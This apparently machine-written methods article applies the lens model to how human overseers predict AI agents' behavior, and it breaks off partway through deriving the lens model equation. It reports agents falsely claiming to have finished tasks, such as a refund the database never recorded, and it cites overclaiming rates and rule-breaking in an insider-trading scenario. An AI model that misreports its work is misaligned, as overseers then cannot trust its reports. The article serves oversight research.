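# Lens model analysis of how human overseers predict AI behavior

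## The lens model, statistical prediction and the forecasting of AI behavior

Lens model analysis is a method from the psychology of judgment for explaining why a person's predictions succeed or fail. An analyst collects many predictions by one person and records what the person could observe in each case and what then happened. With these records, the analyst can compare how the observable facts relate to the outcomes with how they relate to the predictions. Psychologists have studied physicians, weather forecasters and teachers this way. People who supervise AI systems make similar predictions, often without noticing, whenever they accept an answer, hand over a task or decide not to check finished work.

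Suppose an airline handles customer requests with an AI agent, a system that acts through software tools as well as writing text. A customer wants a changed booking and a refund. The agent's closing message states that it has updated the reservation and returned $686 to the customer's card. A supervisor reads the request and the message, has no access to the booking database, and must estimate the probability that the agent did the job. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives this message as an example, and the database had no record of the change.

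The supervisor here is the overseer, a person who forecasts an AI system's behavior in order to supervise it or decide how to use it. The criterion is the behavior she has to forecast. In this case it is whether the booking database ends up in the state the customer asked for, which an analyst can record as a yes or a no. A cue is anything that may bear on the outcome and that she can observe before she knows it, such as the difficulty of the request, the length of the message, its confident tone or the agent's record on earlier bookings.

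Cue validity is how strongly a cue predicts the criterion. Analysts usually express it as a correlation, a number that is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 (or −1) when one of them fixes the other. The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who developed the lens model, called it ecological validity. The adjective is apt, because a cue has its validity in a particular environment and can lose it in another. An agent's claim of success is a good example. Advani examined 9,876 test runs of customer-service agents and sorted the failures by whether the agent had claimed success anyway. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had twelve AI systems review sets of files, and checked the logs to see whether each agent had read at least one line of every file. Suppose, to give the cue its best chance, that every successful run ended in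 a claim of success and that no failed run did apart from those the two studies counted. Their counts then give these upper limits:

| Setting | Runs | Runs with the work done | Failed runs with a false claim | Chance the work is done, given a claim (at most) | Cue validity (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom support (Advani) | 4,050 | 89% | 15 | 99.6% | 0.98 |
| Airline support (Advani) | 1,797 | 78% | about 177 | 89% | 0.70 |
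| File review (Smyth and colleagues) | 1,140 | 32% | 409 | 47% | 0.47 |

An agent's claim to have finished its task is almost always right in telecom support, but wrong more often than right in the file reviews. The settings differ in their tasks, in the AI systems tested and in what counts as done, so we can't tell from the table why the claim's reliability varies. Advani guesses that false claims are rare in telecom because the simulated customer can check the agent's work, but one such setting and 15 false claims are too little evidence to confirm this.

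Cue weight is the counterpart on the overseer's side: how strongly a cue predicts her forecasts, whatever its relation to the outcomes. Achievement, written r_a, is the correlation between her forecasts and the outcomes over many cases. Imagine an overseer who answers "95 percent" after every claim of success and "40 percent" after every other message. The claim then has a cue weight of 1, and her achievement equals the validity of that single cue. She would reach at most 0.98 in telecom support and at most 0.47 in the file reviews, with the same habit and the same diligence. (A correlation does not register forecasts that are too high across the board. An overseer can rank the cases perfectly and still be far too hopeful about all of them.)

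The name "lens" comes from a diagram with the cues in a column in the middle. Lines on the left connect the cues to the criterion, and the strength of each line is that cue's validity. Lines on the right connect the same cues to the forecast, and the strength of each line is that cue's weight. An arc over the top joins the criterion to the forecast and represents achievement. An analyst can work out the left half, which describes the environment, without an overseer, and the right half, which describes the overseer, without knowing any outcomes. Because cues overlap, two overseers who rely on different ones may do equally well.

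A low r_a can therefore have different causes, which call for different remedies. The available cues may carry little information, in which case judging them more carefully won't help. The overseer may rely on the wrong cues, or she may give different answers to cases that look the same, as people often do. The lens model equation, published in 1964, divides achievement into parts that correspond to these causes.

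### From perception to clinical judgment

Brunswik, who trained in Vienna and moved to Berkeley in the 1930s, built the model for visual perception. A person looking at a distant object cannot perceive its size directly and has to infer it from fallible signs, such as the image on the retina, the color and the clarity. Much perception research at the time dealt with illusions, where the inference goes wrong. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues recount in *Brunswik's Lens Model* that Brunswik wanted to study how inference works in natural surroundings. The image of the lens came from his colleague Fritz Heider, who had sketched it in his notebooks but had no interest in the experiments and numbers that Brunswik later supplied.

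He also thought that the unreliability of the signs was a more basic source of error than the perceiver's imperfections. Applied to AI systems, this means that some wrong forecasts are nobody's fault. The airline supervisor who believed the refund message may have made the best use of the signs she had.

In 1955, Kenneth Hammond extended the lens model from perception to professional judgment. Ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test. The criterion was the patients' results on a standard IQ test. The median achievement was 0.47. This figure alone doesn't show how well the clinicians used the scores, because the four scores may contain little more information about IQ than the clinicians extracted. Hammond's design could address this problem because, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, he also measured how each score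 related to the IQ test results and to the clinicians' estimates.

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl separated two tasks that clinicians tended to treat as one: gathering information about a case and combining it into a prediction. He accepted that people are needed for much of the gathering, but asked whether a person or a fixed rule should do the combining. Such a rule, called a statistical predictor, turns coded cues into a forecast without anyone judging the individual case. Later comparisons have mostly favored the rule or found no difference.

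An analyst who has estimated how the cues in the left half of Brunswik's diagram jointly predict the criterion already has a statistical predictor, and can ask Meehl's question of whether it would have predicted better than the overseer on the same cases. This comparison takes little work in AI oversight, because the logs that record the criterion often record many of the cues as well.

### Which forecasts count

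Overseers forecast particular things that an AI system does, such as whether it will answer a question correctly, which of two options it will choose, or whether it will refuse a request or finish a task. The overseer may make the forecast before the system starts or after it reports back. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) begins with a software engineer who wants to know how likely an agent is to succeed before she hands over a repair. She has no report to read, so she has fewer cues than the airline supervisor, but the same analysis applies to both.

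Lens model analysis correlates predictions with outcomes across multiple cases, so it does not apply to predictions about when AI will reach some milestone, which happens at most once. It also does not apply to a general opinion that a system is good, safe or trustworthy unless someone ties that opinion to specific cases. The second exclusion matters because most research on how people judge AI systems is about trust.

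### The Trustworthiness Assessment Model

That research includes the most explicit application of the lens model to people's judgments of AI systems. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, in which a system's actual trustworthiness takes the place of the criterion and the trustworthiness a person perceives takes the place of the forecast. The cues between them may be an accuracy figure in the manual, an explanation of an output, the look of the interface or a company's logo.

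In their account, whether perceived trustworthiness matches actual trustworthiness depends on four conditions, borrowed from David Funder's 1995 theory of how people judge one another's personalities. Relevance is the degree to which a cue indicates actual trustworthiness. Test results, for example, are more relevant than a brand's popularity. Availability means that the person can access the cue. Users seldom have access to information about the quality of the training data, though it may be highly relevant. Detection means that the person notices an available cue, which they may miss under time pressure or when the information is behind an inconspicuous link. Utilization means that the person interprets the cue correctly and gives it appropriate weight.

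Relevance is the same as cue validity, and utilization corresponds to cue weight but also requires that the cue be used correctly. Availability and detection are the useful additions, because the classic analysis assumes that the judge saw every cue on the list. Suppose the airline's database log is one click away from the supervisor's screen and has a cue weight of zero. She may have read the log and dismissed it, or never opened it, and the correlation would be the same in both cases. Schlicker and colleagues also distinguish an accurate assessment from a justified one. A person can use every available cue properly and still be wrong because the cue that mattered was unavailable, in which case the fault lies with whoever designed the display.

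Another level of the model covers cues that people pass on to one another, such as developers' performance figures, certifiers' labels, and colleagues' recommendations or complaints. These cues reflect the standards of the people who produce them, which the recipient may not share. An overseer who relies on a "trustworthy AI" label is relying on the certifier's forecast and the certifier's idea of a good outcome.

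The Trustworthiness Assessment Model is a conceptual proposal made without data, so none of its links has a numerical estimate. How people combine cues is left as an empirical question, though the combination is expected to be nonlinear. The deeper difficulty is that the criterion, actual trustworthiness, is not directly observable and is defined relative to each person's standards. An accuracy of 85 percent may be enough for a novice who would do worse alone, while an expert may demand 95 percent. Without recorded values of actual trustworthiness to compare with a person's perceptions, achievement, the correlation between the two, is undefined.

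Replacing trustworthiness with a recorded behavior, such as a correct answer or a refusal, removes the difficulty. But it leaves out fairness, integrity and the other qualities that the model includes under trustworthiness, except where someone can define them as events that either happen or do not. This loss seems acceptable for an overseer who must decide whether to check a refund.

Later work with the model has not supplied the numbers. In *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues held 51 interviews with 65 people who had used an AI "virtual doctor", and found that participants differed in how they looked for cues and interpreted them. Interviews can reveal which cues people mention, but they are a weak guide to cue weights, which have to be estimated from the judgments themselves. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) used the framework to compare how students and employees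 saw their university's chatbot and ChatGPT, and reports that it did not test the mechanisms experimentally.

Analysts cannot simply substitute trust ratings for forecasts. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) compared people's ratings of a system with how well they predicted it. People who found the system more predictable predicted it somewhat better, but those who trusted it more predicted it worse. If this pattern holds more generally, a study that uses trust to measure predictive ability may get the direction of the relationship wrong.

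### AI as judge and AI as the thing judged

So far, the AI system has been the thing a person judges. Other researchers have applied the lens model with the AI system as the judge, and their results are easy to mistake for evidence about overseers. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, gave ten AI systems 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, all on the right to a fair trial and each coded as 45 yes-or-no features. They estimated how much weight the court's decisions put on each feature, then did the same for each AI system. The similarity between a system's weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, on a scale from −1 to 1. No person in the study predicted what the AI systems would decide.

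In their follow-up on consumer credit, five AI systems sorted loan applicants into good and bad risks and agreed with the historical record in only 44 to 54 percent of cases, about as often as random guessing would. Yet the systems' decisions were highly predictable from the applicants' data. A simple regression separated the applicants a system would accept from those it would reject with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91 to 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the AI system's decision is treated as the criterion in the lens model, an overseer forecasting which applicants the system would accept would face a very predictable environment, even though the system judged credit risk poorly. An overseer's task may call for forecasting what a system will decide or whether its decision will be right, and a system can be easy to predict on the first without being accurate.

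Results about AI judges also do not transfer to people without further evidence. Advani found that AI judges rated runs that ended in confident language as more complete, whether or not the agent had succeeded. No people took part in that comparison, so it does not show whether human readers would make the same mistake. Human and AI judges differed in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), which describes AI systems as judges of whether a text is AI-written. On a set of German chat messages, human participants in a separate experiment scored 0.82 on the same scale at telling human texts from AI ones. The smallest of four commercial AI systems scored between 0.20 and 0.34, depending on the prompt, which means that its confidence ratings tended to rank the texts in reverse order. Laubrock also notes that researchers can inspect the internal states that lead an AI judge from text to answer,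 but have to infer a human judge's use of cues from the judgments.

No published study appears to report the full lens model statistics for people's forecasts of an AI system, though some come close. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski et al., 2026) found that participants predicted an algorithm's behavior correctly 85 percent of the time when it met three conditions, which the paper calls availability, compactness and alignment, and 54 percent of the time otherwise. These figures measure accuracy, the arc at the top of the diagram, and show how much it depends on the algorithm, but they don't show which cues participants used.

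In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) collected more of the data that a lens model analysis needs. They showed 418 people in the United Kingdom 15 skin images each, together with an AI system's melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the regions that had influenced the result. For every image, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, but they had trouble distinguishing the three. Their ratings did not get closer to the system's actual performance over the 15 cases. The researchers measured how far the ratings deviated from that performance and did not set out to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each score. Someone could try to estimate those weights, because the cues vary from image to image, the correct diagnoses are known and the data are public. With only 15 cases per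 person, individual estimates would be very uncertain, so an analyst would probably have to pool participants who saw the same images.

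## Choosing the behavior, the cases and the cues

The skin-image study by Ventura and colleagues has nearly everything a lens model analysis needs, but it has too few cases per person, and no later analysis can add more. Before collecting the first forecast, researchers make most of the decisions that determine what such an analysis can find out.

### A criterion that someone else can score

The criterion should be a behavior that a third party can score without asking the overseer, such as the final state of a booking database or whether a piece of code passes its test suite. A rating of how helpful an answer was does not qualify if the person who made the forecast also gives the rating, because her forecast may influence it.

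Finding an outcome to compare judgments with was the hard part for most of the lens model's history. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, reviewed 143 studies of how people weight cues. Of the 74 in Brunswik's tradition, 72 percent never compared the judgments with an outcome, in some cases because none was available. Analysts of AI behavior usually have one, because the log of a run tends to contain its result.

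An automatic score can be wrong too. An audit of τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for AI agents, found errors such as wrong answer keys in 24 of its original 50 airline tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that agents' stated confidence matched their success noticeably better on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident. An overseer who rightly expected it to succeed would look overconfident too, and her data would not show that the answer key was at fault.

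Some behaviors need a reader to score them. Two people who haven't seen the forecasts can use a written rule to decide, for example, whether a reply that helps with half of a request counts as a refusal. An AI judge is cheaper. *MARO* (2026), which tests question answering on Korean policy reports, reviews the problems with AI judges, which favor long answers, answers in certain positions and text they generated themselves, and may change their verdict on a second call. The preference for length is most harmful when length is also one of the cues. If the judge passes long answers more readily, length appears to be a more valid cue than it is, and an overseer who trusts long answers looks more accurate than she is. It helps to have people rescore a sample to check whether the judge's errors correlate with any of the listed cues.

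### Repeated runs and the accuracy ceiling

An AI system that gets the same task twice may succeed once and fail once. Most systems choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Results still vary at zero temperature because hardware rounding and server load affect them. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, at zero temperature where they could set it, and found low consistency in all 15 systems. In *When Elo Lies* (2026), MiniMax-M2 received competitive-programming ratings of 1832, 1503 and 1483 in its first three runs on identical problems.

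This variation puts a ceiling on the achievement of anyone who forecasts before the run starts. Suppose that the system has a fixed chance of success on each case, p. The outcome of a single run then equals p plus a deviation that is pure luck. Even someone who knew every p exactly could not anticipate the luck, so her forecasts would correlate imperfectly with the outcomes. The limit depends on the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in single-run outcomes that comes from differences between cases:

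ICC = variance of p ÷ (variance of p + average of p(1 − p))

highest possible r_a = √ICC

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 AI systems 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts, and had an official online judge test every program. On these problems, the median intraclass correlation was 0.744, which puts the ceiling on an overseer's achievement at about 0.86. The ceiling ranges from about 0.77 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.97 for Qwen-Turbo. An overseer with an achievement of 0.60 on the median system has therefore reached 70 percent of what was possible, so her errors reflect less badly on her than the 0.60 alone would suggest.

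The ceiling on prediction accuracy is fairly high here because about 80 percent of the problems came out the same way on all five runs. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.3, and most problems were either clearly within a system's ability or clearly beyond it. Higher temperatures or more tasks of medium difficulty would lower the ceiling.

An analyst can raise the ceiling by scoring forecasts against the share of successes over several runs, which averages out some of the luck. With the median system, three runs raise it from 0.86 to 0.95 and five runs to 0.97. But every rerun uses money that could pay for a new case. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems. Pilots of that size estimated the intraclass correlation to within about 0.1 on average. Their advice seems right for forecasting studies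 too, since an analyst who knows the ceiling can allow for it without further runs.

None of this applies to the airline supervisor, who makes her forecast after the run, with its report in front of her. By then chance has already affected the run, and the report may contain traces of its effects, so her criterion has to be the outcome of that particular run.

Wording is another source of variation. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote test questions without changing their meaning. In 11 of 12 combinations of system and question set, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the correctness of Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in 6.6 percent of repeats and 17.2 percent of rewordings. For about 15 percent of TruthfulQA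 questions, the typical system's result on the original wording was the opposite of its result on most of the rewordings.

The analyst has to decide whether a case is one particular message or the request behind it. An overseer who approves an agent to handle seat changes is predicting how well it will handle a request that each customer phrases differently, so the fair criterion is its success rate over many phrasings. If she is predicting how it will handle one customer's message, that message is the case.

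### Sampling the cases

Brunswik thought that psychologists took great care in sampling people but almost none in sampling the situations they put people in. His alternative, representative design, draws cases at random from the environment the results are meant to apply to, so that the cues keep their natural frequencies, their correlations with one another and their validities. In his 1944 study, an experimenter followed a student for four weeks, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, 180 times in all. Brunswik also allowed two other ways to choose cases. Researchers could pick cases to cover the main types, which he considered primitive, or cover the whole population, which he knew might be infeasible. Hogarth (2005) states the full requirement, that both the participants and the situations should represent the populations to which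 researchers generalize.

Representative sampling also keeps failures in proportion to successes, and both matter to an overseer of AI systems. Brunswik wrote in 1956 that the method lets researchers take account of "occasional major failures" while fully recognizing the favorable cases (quoted in Brunswik Society, 2022).

Drawing requests at random from an agent's logs is much easier than following a student, as Brunswik did. Deciding which requests form the population is still difficult, and Brunswik conceded that his study had never defined its population precisely. If a filter passes only unusual bookings to the supervisor, the sample should come from those bookings, because she never sees the others.

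The main alternative is to construct cases by crossing the cues, so that every value of one occurs equally often with every value of the others. This separates the effects of the cues and makes the regression more stable. But it also removes the correlations that let people substitute one cue for another in daily work, and it can produce cases that never occur, such as a cheerful claim of success above an error code. Researchers in Brunswik's tradition have often crossed the cues anyway. Dhami and colleagues found that 33 of the 42 such studies with constructed cases did so, and that none of the 33 removed the unrealistic combinations.

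The evidence is mixed on whether using constructed cases changes the estimated cue weights. In six of the nine comparisons that Dhami and colleagues collected, people weighted or combined cues differently in constructed and realistic cases. The other three found no difference. In the most striking comparison, livestock experts rating the breeding quality of pigs seemed to use nine to eleven cues with constructed descriptions and fewer than three with photographs. But each expert saw only eight photographs, and a regression on eight cases could hardly have detected many more cues.

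The evidence on selected cases is stronger. In a study by Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues, people answered general-knowledge questions and stated how sure they were. On a selected set of questions, they were 66.7 percent confident on average but only 52.9 percent correct, the usual pattern of overconfidence. When asked which of two randomly chosen German cities was larger, they were 70.8 percent confident and 71.7 percent correct. A later review of 130 data sets found the same contrast. The likely reason is that quiz writers favor questions on which an obvious cue misleads. Having one of the world's busiest airports is a fair sign of a large city, but relying on it would have led people to pick Atlanta over Baltimore, which was more populous. A collection of prompts that trick AI systems is a similarly selected set, so an overseer may seem naive when tested on it even if her cue weights suit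 her daily work.

A cue's validity depends on which runs the analyst selects, as Advani's airline runs show. If every successful run ended in a claim of success, then 89 percent of the runs with a claim were successful, and the claim's validity was 0.70. If an analyst instead selects equal numbers of successes and failures from the same agents, about 45 percent of the failed runs still contain a false claim, but only 69 percent of the runs with a claim are successful, and the validity falls to 0.62. If an analyst collects only runs with a claim of success, in order to study convincing failures, the cue never varies and its validity can't be computed.

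Selection is hard to avoid when the behavior is rare. If an agent issues an unauthorized refund once in a thousand requests, a random sample of 200 has an 82 percent chance of containing none. The analyst can instead take every known instance plus a random fraction of the other requests, record both sampling rates, and weight the cases back to their natural proportions. Weighting corrects the cue validities but may not correct the forecasts, because an overseer who sees an unauthorized refund in every third case will come to expect them. The analyst can tell her the natural rate, but the cases she has just seen may still influence her.

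### Listing and coding the cues

Candidate cues can come from the task, from the system's record, from its output and from the overseer herself. Interviews with overseers, observation of their work and a reading of past cases will all suggest some. Only what an overseer can observe before she makes her forecast qualifies. For the airline example, a first list might look like this:

| Source | Candidate cue | Coding |
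|---|---|---|
| Task | Size of the request | Number of separate changes the customer wants |
| Task | Ambiguity | Number of three independent raters who find a needed detail missing |
| Record | Past success on this type of request | Share of successes, with the number of runs behind it |
| Output | Claim of success | Yes or no, by a written definition |
| Output | Length of the closing message | Number of words |
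| Output | Hedging | Number of expressions from a fixed list |
| Overseer | Inspection of the database log | Yes or no, from the record of her clicks |
| Overseer | Own ability to do the task | Her estimate, before she reads the agent's message |

The record of clicks separates an overseer who dismissed the log from one who never opened it.

Some lens model researchers, cited by Dhami and colleagues, argue that cues should keep their original units, such as an age in years rather than "young" or "old". An overseer who sees a word count of 427 can decide whether that is long. If the analyst labels it "long" first, the analyst has already made part of the judgment under study. In most of the studies with constructed cases, however, the researcher interpreted the cues.

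Coding counts and clicks takes no judgment. Hedging and ambiguity need at least two coders who work separately and don't know the outcomes, because someone who knows that a run failed will tend to find its report evasive. Random coding error, which appears as disagreement between coders, reduces a cue's measured validity to its true validity times the square root of the coding's reliability. A cue with a true validity of 0.50 and a reliability of 0.64 therefore has a measured validity of 0.40. An AI system can code thousands of cases quickly, but its coding needs the same check against human coders. Faghih and colleagues used AI systems to judge whether two wordings of a question were equivalent, then had human annotators judge 1,072 of the pairs. The annotators agreed with the AI systems on 97 to 98 percent of them.

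Cues from the system's record should come from earlier runs or a separate batch. If the same runs supply both the record and the criterion, chance makes the two look related. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, asked whether a system's inconsistency on a question predicts how much its success rate will change when irrelevant text is added. In one estimate, the rank correlation was 0.66 when the same runs were used for both measurements, compared with 0.21 when the runs were separate.

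No list of cues is complete, but an analyst can get some warning of missing cues from residual agreement (C), the correlation between what the listed cues leave unexplained in the outcomes and in the forecasts. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a meta-analysis of lens model studies in 259 task environments, reports an average C of 0.03 where the researcher gave people the cues and 0.13 where people had to find or assess the cues themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth take the difference to mean that people relied on information the researchers had left out. Overseers reading free text also have to find the cues themselves, so an analyst should expect to miss some of what they use.

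### Collecting the forecasts

Asking overseers for the probability that the agent will succeed shows how confident they are. Asking whether it will succeed is simplest, but an overseer who thinks success is slightly more likely than not and one who is almost certain will both answer yes.

Dhami and colleagues argue that people may judge differently when the answer format differs from the one they use at work. They criticize a study that had physicians rate how likely they were to prescribe a drug, since a physician either prescribes it or doesn't. The objection applies here because an overseer either checks a refund or lets it through. The analyst can ask for the probability first and then the decision, which takes a few more seconds per case.

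Probability forecasts also need a score that rewards overseers for reporting what they believe, such as the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, averaged over cases, and lower is better. If an overseer correctly believes that an agent has a 70 percent chance of succeeding, her expected score is 0.21 if she answers 70 percent, 0.25 if she answers 50 percent, and 0.30 if she answers 100 percent. Rabanser and colleagues apply the same score to agents' forecasts of their own success.

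Some overseers have to predict which of many possible actions an agent will take. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) studied answer formats for such predictions in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*. They had 86 people watch an AI agent play a four-in-a-row game on a 36-square board and predict its next move on four occasions. Of the 86, 10 people named the right square on the first occasion, 3 on the second, 3 on the third and 80 on the fourth. When nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone succeeds, right-or-wrong scoring can't show whether one group predicts better than another, and the researchers found no significant difference between groups that had seen different explanations of the agent's play.

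Koujalgi and colleagues then gave partial credit based on the agent's evaluation of every square. Participants lost one rank for naming the agent's second choice and twelve for naming its thirteenth. Some failures looked much better under the new scoring. On the second prediction, 62 percent of participants had picked the same wrong square, which was among the agent's four highest-rated squares. But the gain in statistical power was small. One difference between groups became significant, on the first prediction, with a p-value of 0.042, which is weak evidence when it is the only one among several comparisons. In a reanalysis of an older study with 124 people and four possible actions per decision, no difference became significant. They say it is unclear whether their measures are good enough.

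Partial credit also requires the system's ranking of the options it rejected, which overseers of commercial systems seldom have. Asking the person for a probability on each of a few options avoids this requirement, but it measures how unsure the person is rather than how close they came to the system's preferences, which is what partial credit measures.

The overseer has to record a forecast before learning the outcome, because people who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it. In a study from the 1970s, students rated the chances of various results of President Nixon's trips to Peking and Moscow. Afterwards, they remembered giving higher ratings than they actually had to the results they thought had happened. Koujalgi and colleagues prevented this by locking the button that advanced the game until participants had submitted a prediction. Revealing the outcome after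 each case lets people learn, which can change their cue weights. That is a reason to withhold feedback if the analyst wants to describe stable weights.

Each overseer should forecast many cases, because cue weights differ from person to person. If one overseer trusts long reports and another distrusts them, their weights on length cancel out in the average, which then describes neither of them. In the environments that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, an average of 19 people made 88 judgments each. Experiments on AI systems have tended to use more people and fewer cases, such as the one in which 86 people made four predictions each. The number of cases needed grows with the number of cues. It also helps to repeat some cases, spaced well apart, because differences between a person's forecasts for the same case measure inconsistency directly. Participants should already know the work, since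 Dhami and colleagues point out that novices have no settled way of judging for the analyst to describe.

### Predictive cues and causes

Suppose that in the logs, the airline agent fails more often when customers write long messages. The supervisor can use length as a cue without knowing why it works. But the airline can't tell from this correlation whether asking customers to be brief would help, because long messages may come from people with complicated bookings. The airline can investigate by rerunning the agent from the same starting point with a single feature changed, which a physician can't do with a patient.

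Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant text this way. They took up to 500 questions from each of four question sets and put about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of made-up words in front of each question. They ran each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, spread across ten different passages of made-up words. The effect on a question is its success rate with the text minus its success rate without it.

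A raw difference like this is partly due to chance. If a system has a 50 percent chance of giving a particular answer under both conditions, two batches of 20 runs will still differ by about 12 or 13 percentage points on average. To measure this noise, the researchers drew mock "with" and "without" batches, both from the runs without extra text, so any difference between them had to be chance. They then subtracted the average mock difference from the observed one.

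On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects, the extra text lowered gpt-5.4's accuracy by only 2.1 points, but success rates on single questions moved more, in both directions. After the correction, they moved by 4.6 points on average, and the worst-hit tenth of the questions lost 26 points. The largest loss in the worst-hit tenth for any of the eight systems was 53 points, for Mistral-Large-3 on a set of graduate-level science questions. The newest OpenAI system in the test, gpt-5.5, was much steadier, losing at most 12 points in that tenth.

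Meaningless text is therefore a poor cue, even though it affects behavior. It changes answers, but it helps about as often as it harms, so an overseer who sees it can't predict much about whether the AI will do better or worse. Long customer messages could instead be a good cue that has little effect on behavior. If padding short requests with irrelevant sentences doesn't change the airline agent's success rate, complicated bookings become the more likely explanation for its failures, and asking customers for shorter messages won't help.

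Testing is harder when the system chooses between options, because it may favor whichever comes first. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) asked AI shoppers to choose between two products after adding one sentence, such as a claim of scarcity, to one product's description and leaving price, rating and specifications unchanged. Across 113,472 trials, the sentence appeared equally often on each product and in each position, so a preference for the first slot or for one particular product cancels out.

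In other experiments, features that should hardly matter have had large effects on AI agents:

- A preselected option raised its share of choices from 50 percent to about 92 percent among agents without reasoning and 86 percent among those with high reasoning, in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026). A social endorsement raised it to 96 and 98 percent, although an endorsement may carry some real information.
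- In the shopping experiments of *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), the effect of persuasive statements ranged from negligible to more than 50 percentage points. Human shoppers shifted by about 7 points on average across order, price, rating and such statements, less than any of the AI systems.
- Rewordings without moral relevance changed how often agents broke the rules in an insider-trading scenario, in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026). For Qwen3 235B the rate varied by 49 points, and other systems varied more. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B committed no violation in 27,000 trials.
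- *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) used pairs of prompts that differ in demographic details. Standard alignment training improved the answers overall and widened the gap in quality between groups.

An overseer who asks herself what she would do is likely to overlook such features, since people in the shopping experiments barely reacted to them. She also can't simply learn a list of them. For example, the wording of the insider-trading scenario has no validity for the three systems that never broke the rules, because their behavior didn't vary.

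Rerunning an agent has limits. One that issues refunds has to be rerun on a copy of the database. Some features also can't be changed alone, since a more complicated booking is a different task. The agent writes its closing message after it has acted, so deleting "I have refunded your card" from that message doesn't change the database. But the deletion may well change the supervisor's forecast, so editing messages is a good way to test how she uses a cue.

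### Fixing the version

All these measurements describe one AI system in one configuration. The analyst should record the exact version, standing instructions, tools, temperature and amount of reasoning allowed, and hold them constant until the last forecast is in. The analyst should also record the dates of the runs.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a change matters. Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of the system Qwen3 with step-by-step reasoning switched off and on. Reasoning lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by an average of 3.0 points, which an overseer might reasonably ignore. But across different wordings, the systems became more likely to answer 25 percent of the questions correctly and less likely to answer another 32 percent correctly, so a forecaster who had learned which questions the system could handle would have had to relearn more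 than half of them.

After such a change, the cue validities, the accuracy ceiling and the effects found by rerunning need to be measured again. The record of past successes describes a system that is no longer in use, and a statistical predictor built on the old cases may become less accurate. Lists of fragile questions don't carry over well between systems either. In the experiment with meaningless text, the effects on single questions had an average correlation of 0.00 between systems on MMLU-Pro. The list of cues and the coding rules can still be used. The overseer's cue weights may also stay the same, since they describe her. That can be a problem if she doesn't know about the update, because she will go on trusting the same cues although their validity has changed.

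Providers can also change a hosted system without an announcement. *GardenBench* (2026) offers a safeguard: a set of tests that runs the same prompts on a system every day and costs less than $50 to run in full. An analyst can do the same with a few dozen of the study's own cases. Success rates should be compared case by case over several runs, because a stable average may hide gains and losses that cancel out.

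## Computing the lens model statistics

Once the forecasts are collected, the analyst has a table with one row per case. Each row contains the coded cues, the overseer's forecast and the outcome, entered as 1 if the AI system did what the overseer was asked to forecast and 0 if it didn't. All the lens model statistics come from two regressions on this table.

### Two regressions and one equation

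A multiple regression finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues, plus a constant, as close as possible to some other quantity. "Close" means that the squared misses add up to the smallest possible total. The analyst runs one regression on the outcomes, O, and one on the forecasts, F, with the same cues and the same cases:

O = Ô + e

F = F̂ + u

Ô ("O-hat") is the weighted sum that best fits the outcomes, and e is the remainder that it misses. F̂ and u are the same for the forecasts. Four correlations summarize the results:

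- Predictability, R_e, is the correlation between O and Ô. It measures how well the cues together predict the outcomes.
- Consistency, R_s, is the correlation between F and F̂. It measures how closely the forecasts follow one fixed weighting of the cues.
- Matching, G, is the correlation between Ô and F̂. It measures how far the overseer's weighting leads to the same predictions as the best weighting.
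- Residual agreement, C, is the correlation between the two remainders, e and u.

Together they determine achievement:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

Ledyard Tucker published the equation in this form in 1964, as a three-page alternative to the formulas in two papers by Hammond, Hursch and their colleagues. The derivation relies on the fact that the remainder from a regression has no correlation with any cue in the regression. If it did correlate with a cue, changing that cue's weight would reduce the errors further, so the weights would not have been the best ones.

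1. Rescale O and F so that each has a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation then equals their covariance, the average product of their deviations from their means, so r_a = Cov(O, F).
2. Replace O and F by their parts: Cov(O, F) = Cov(Ô, F̂) + Cov(Ô, u) + Cov(e, F̂) + Cov(e, u).
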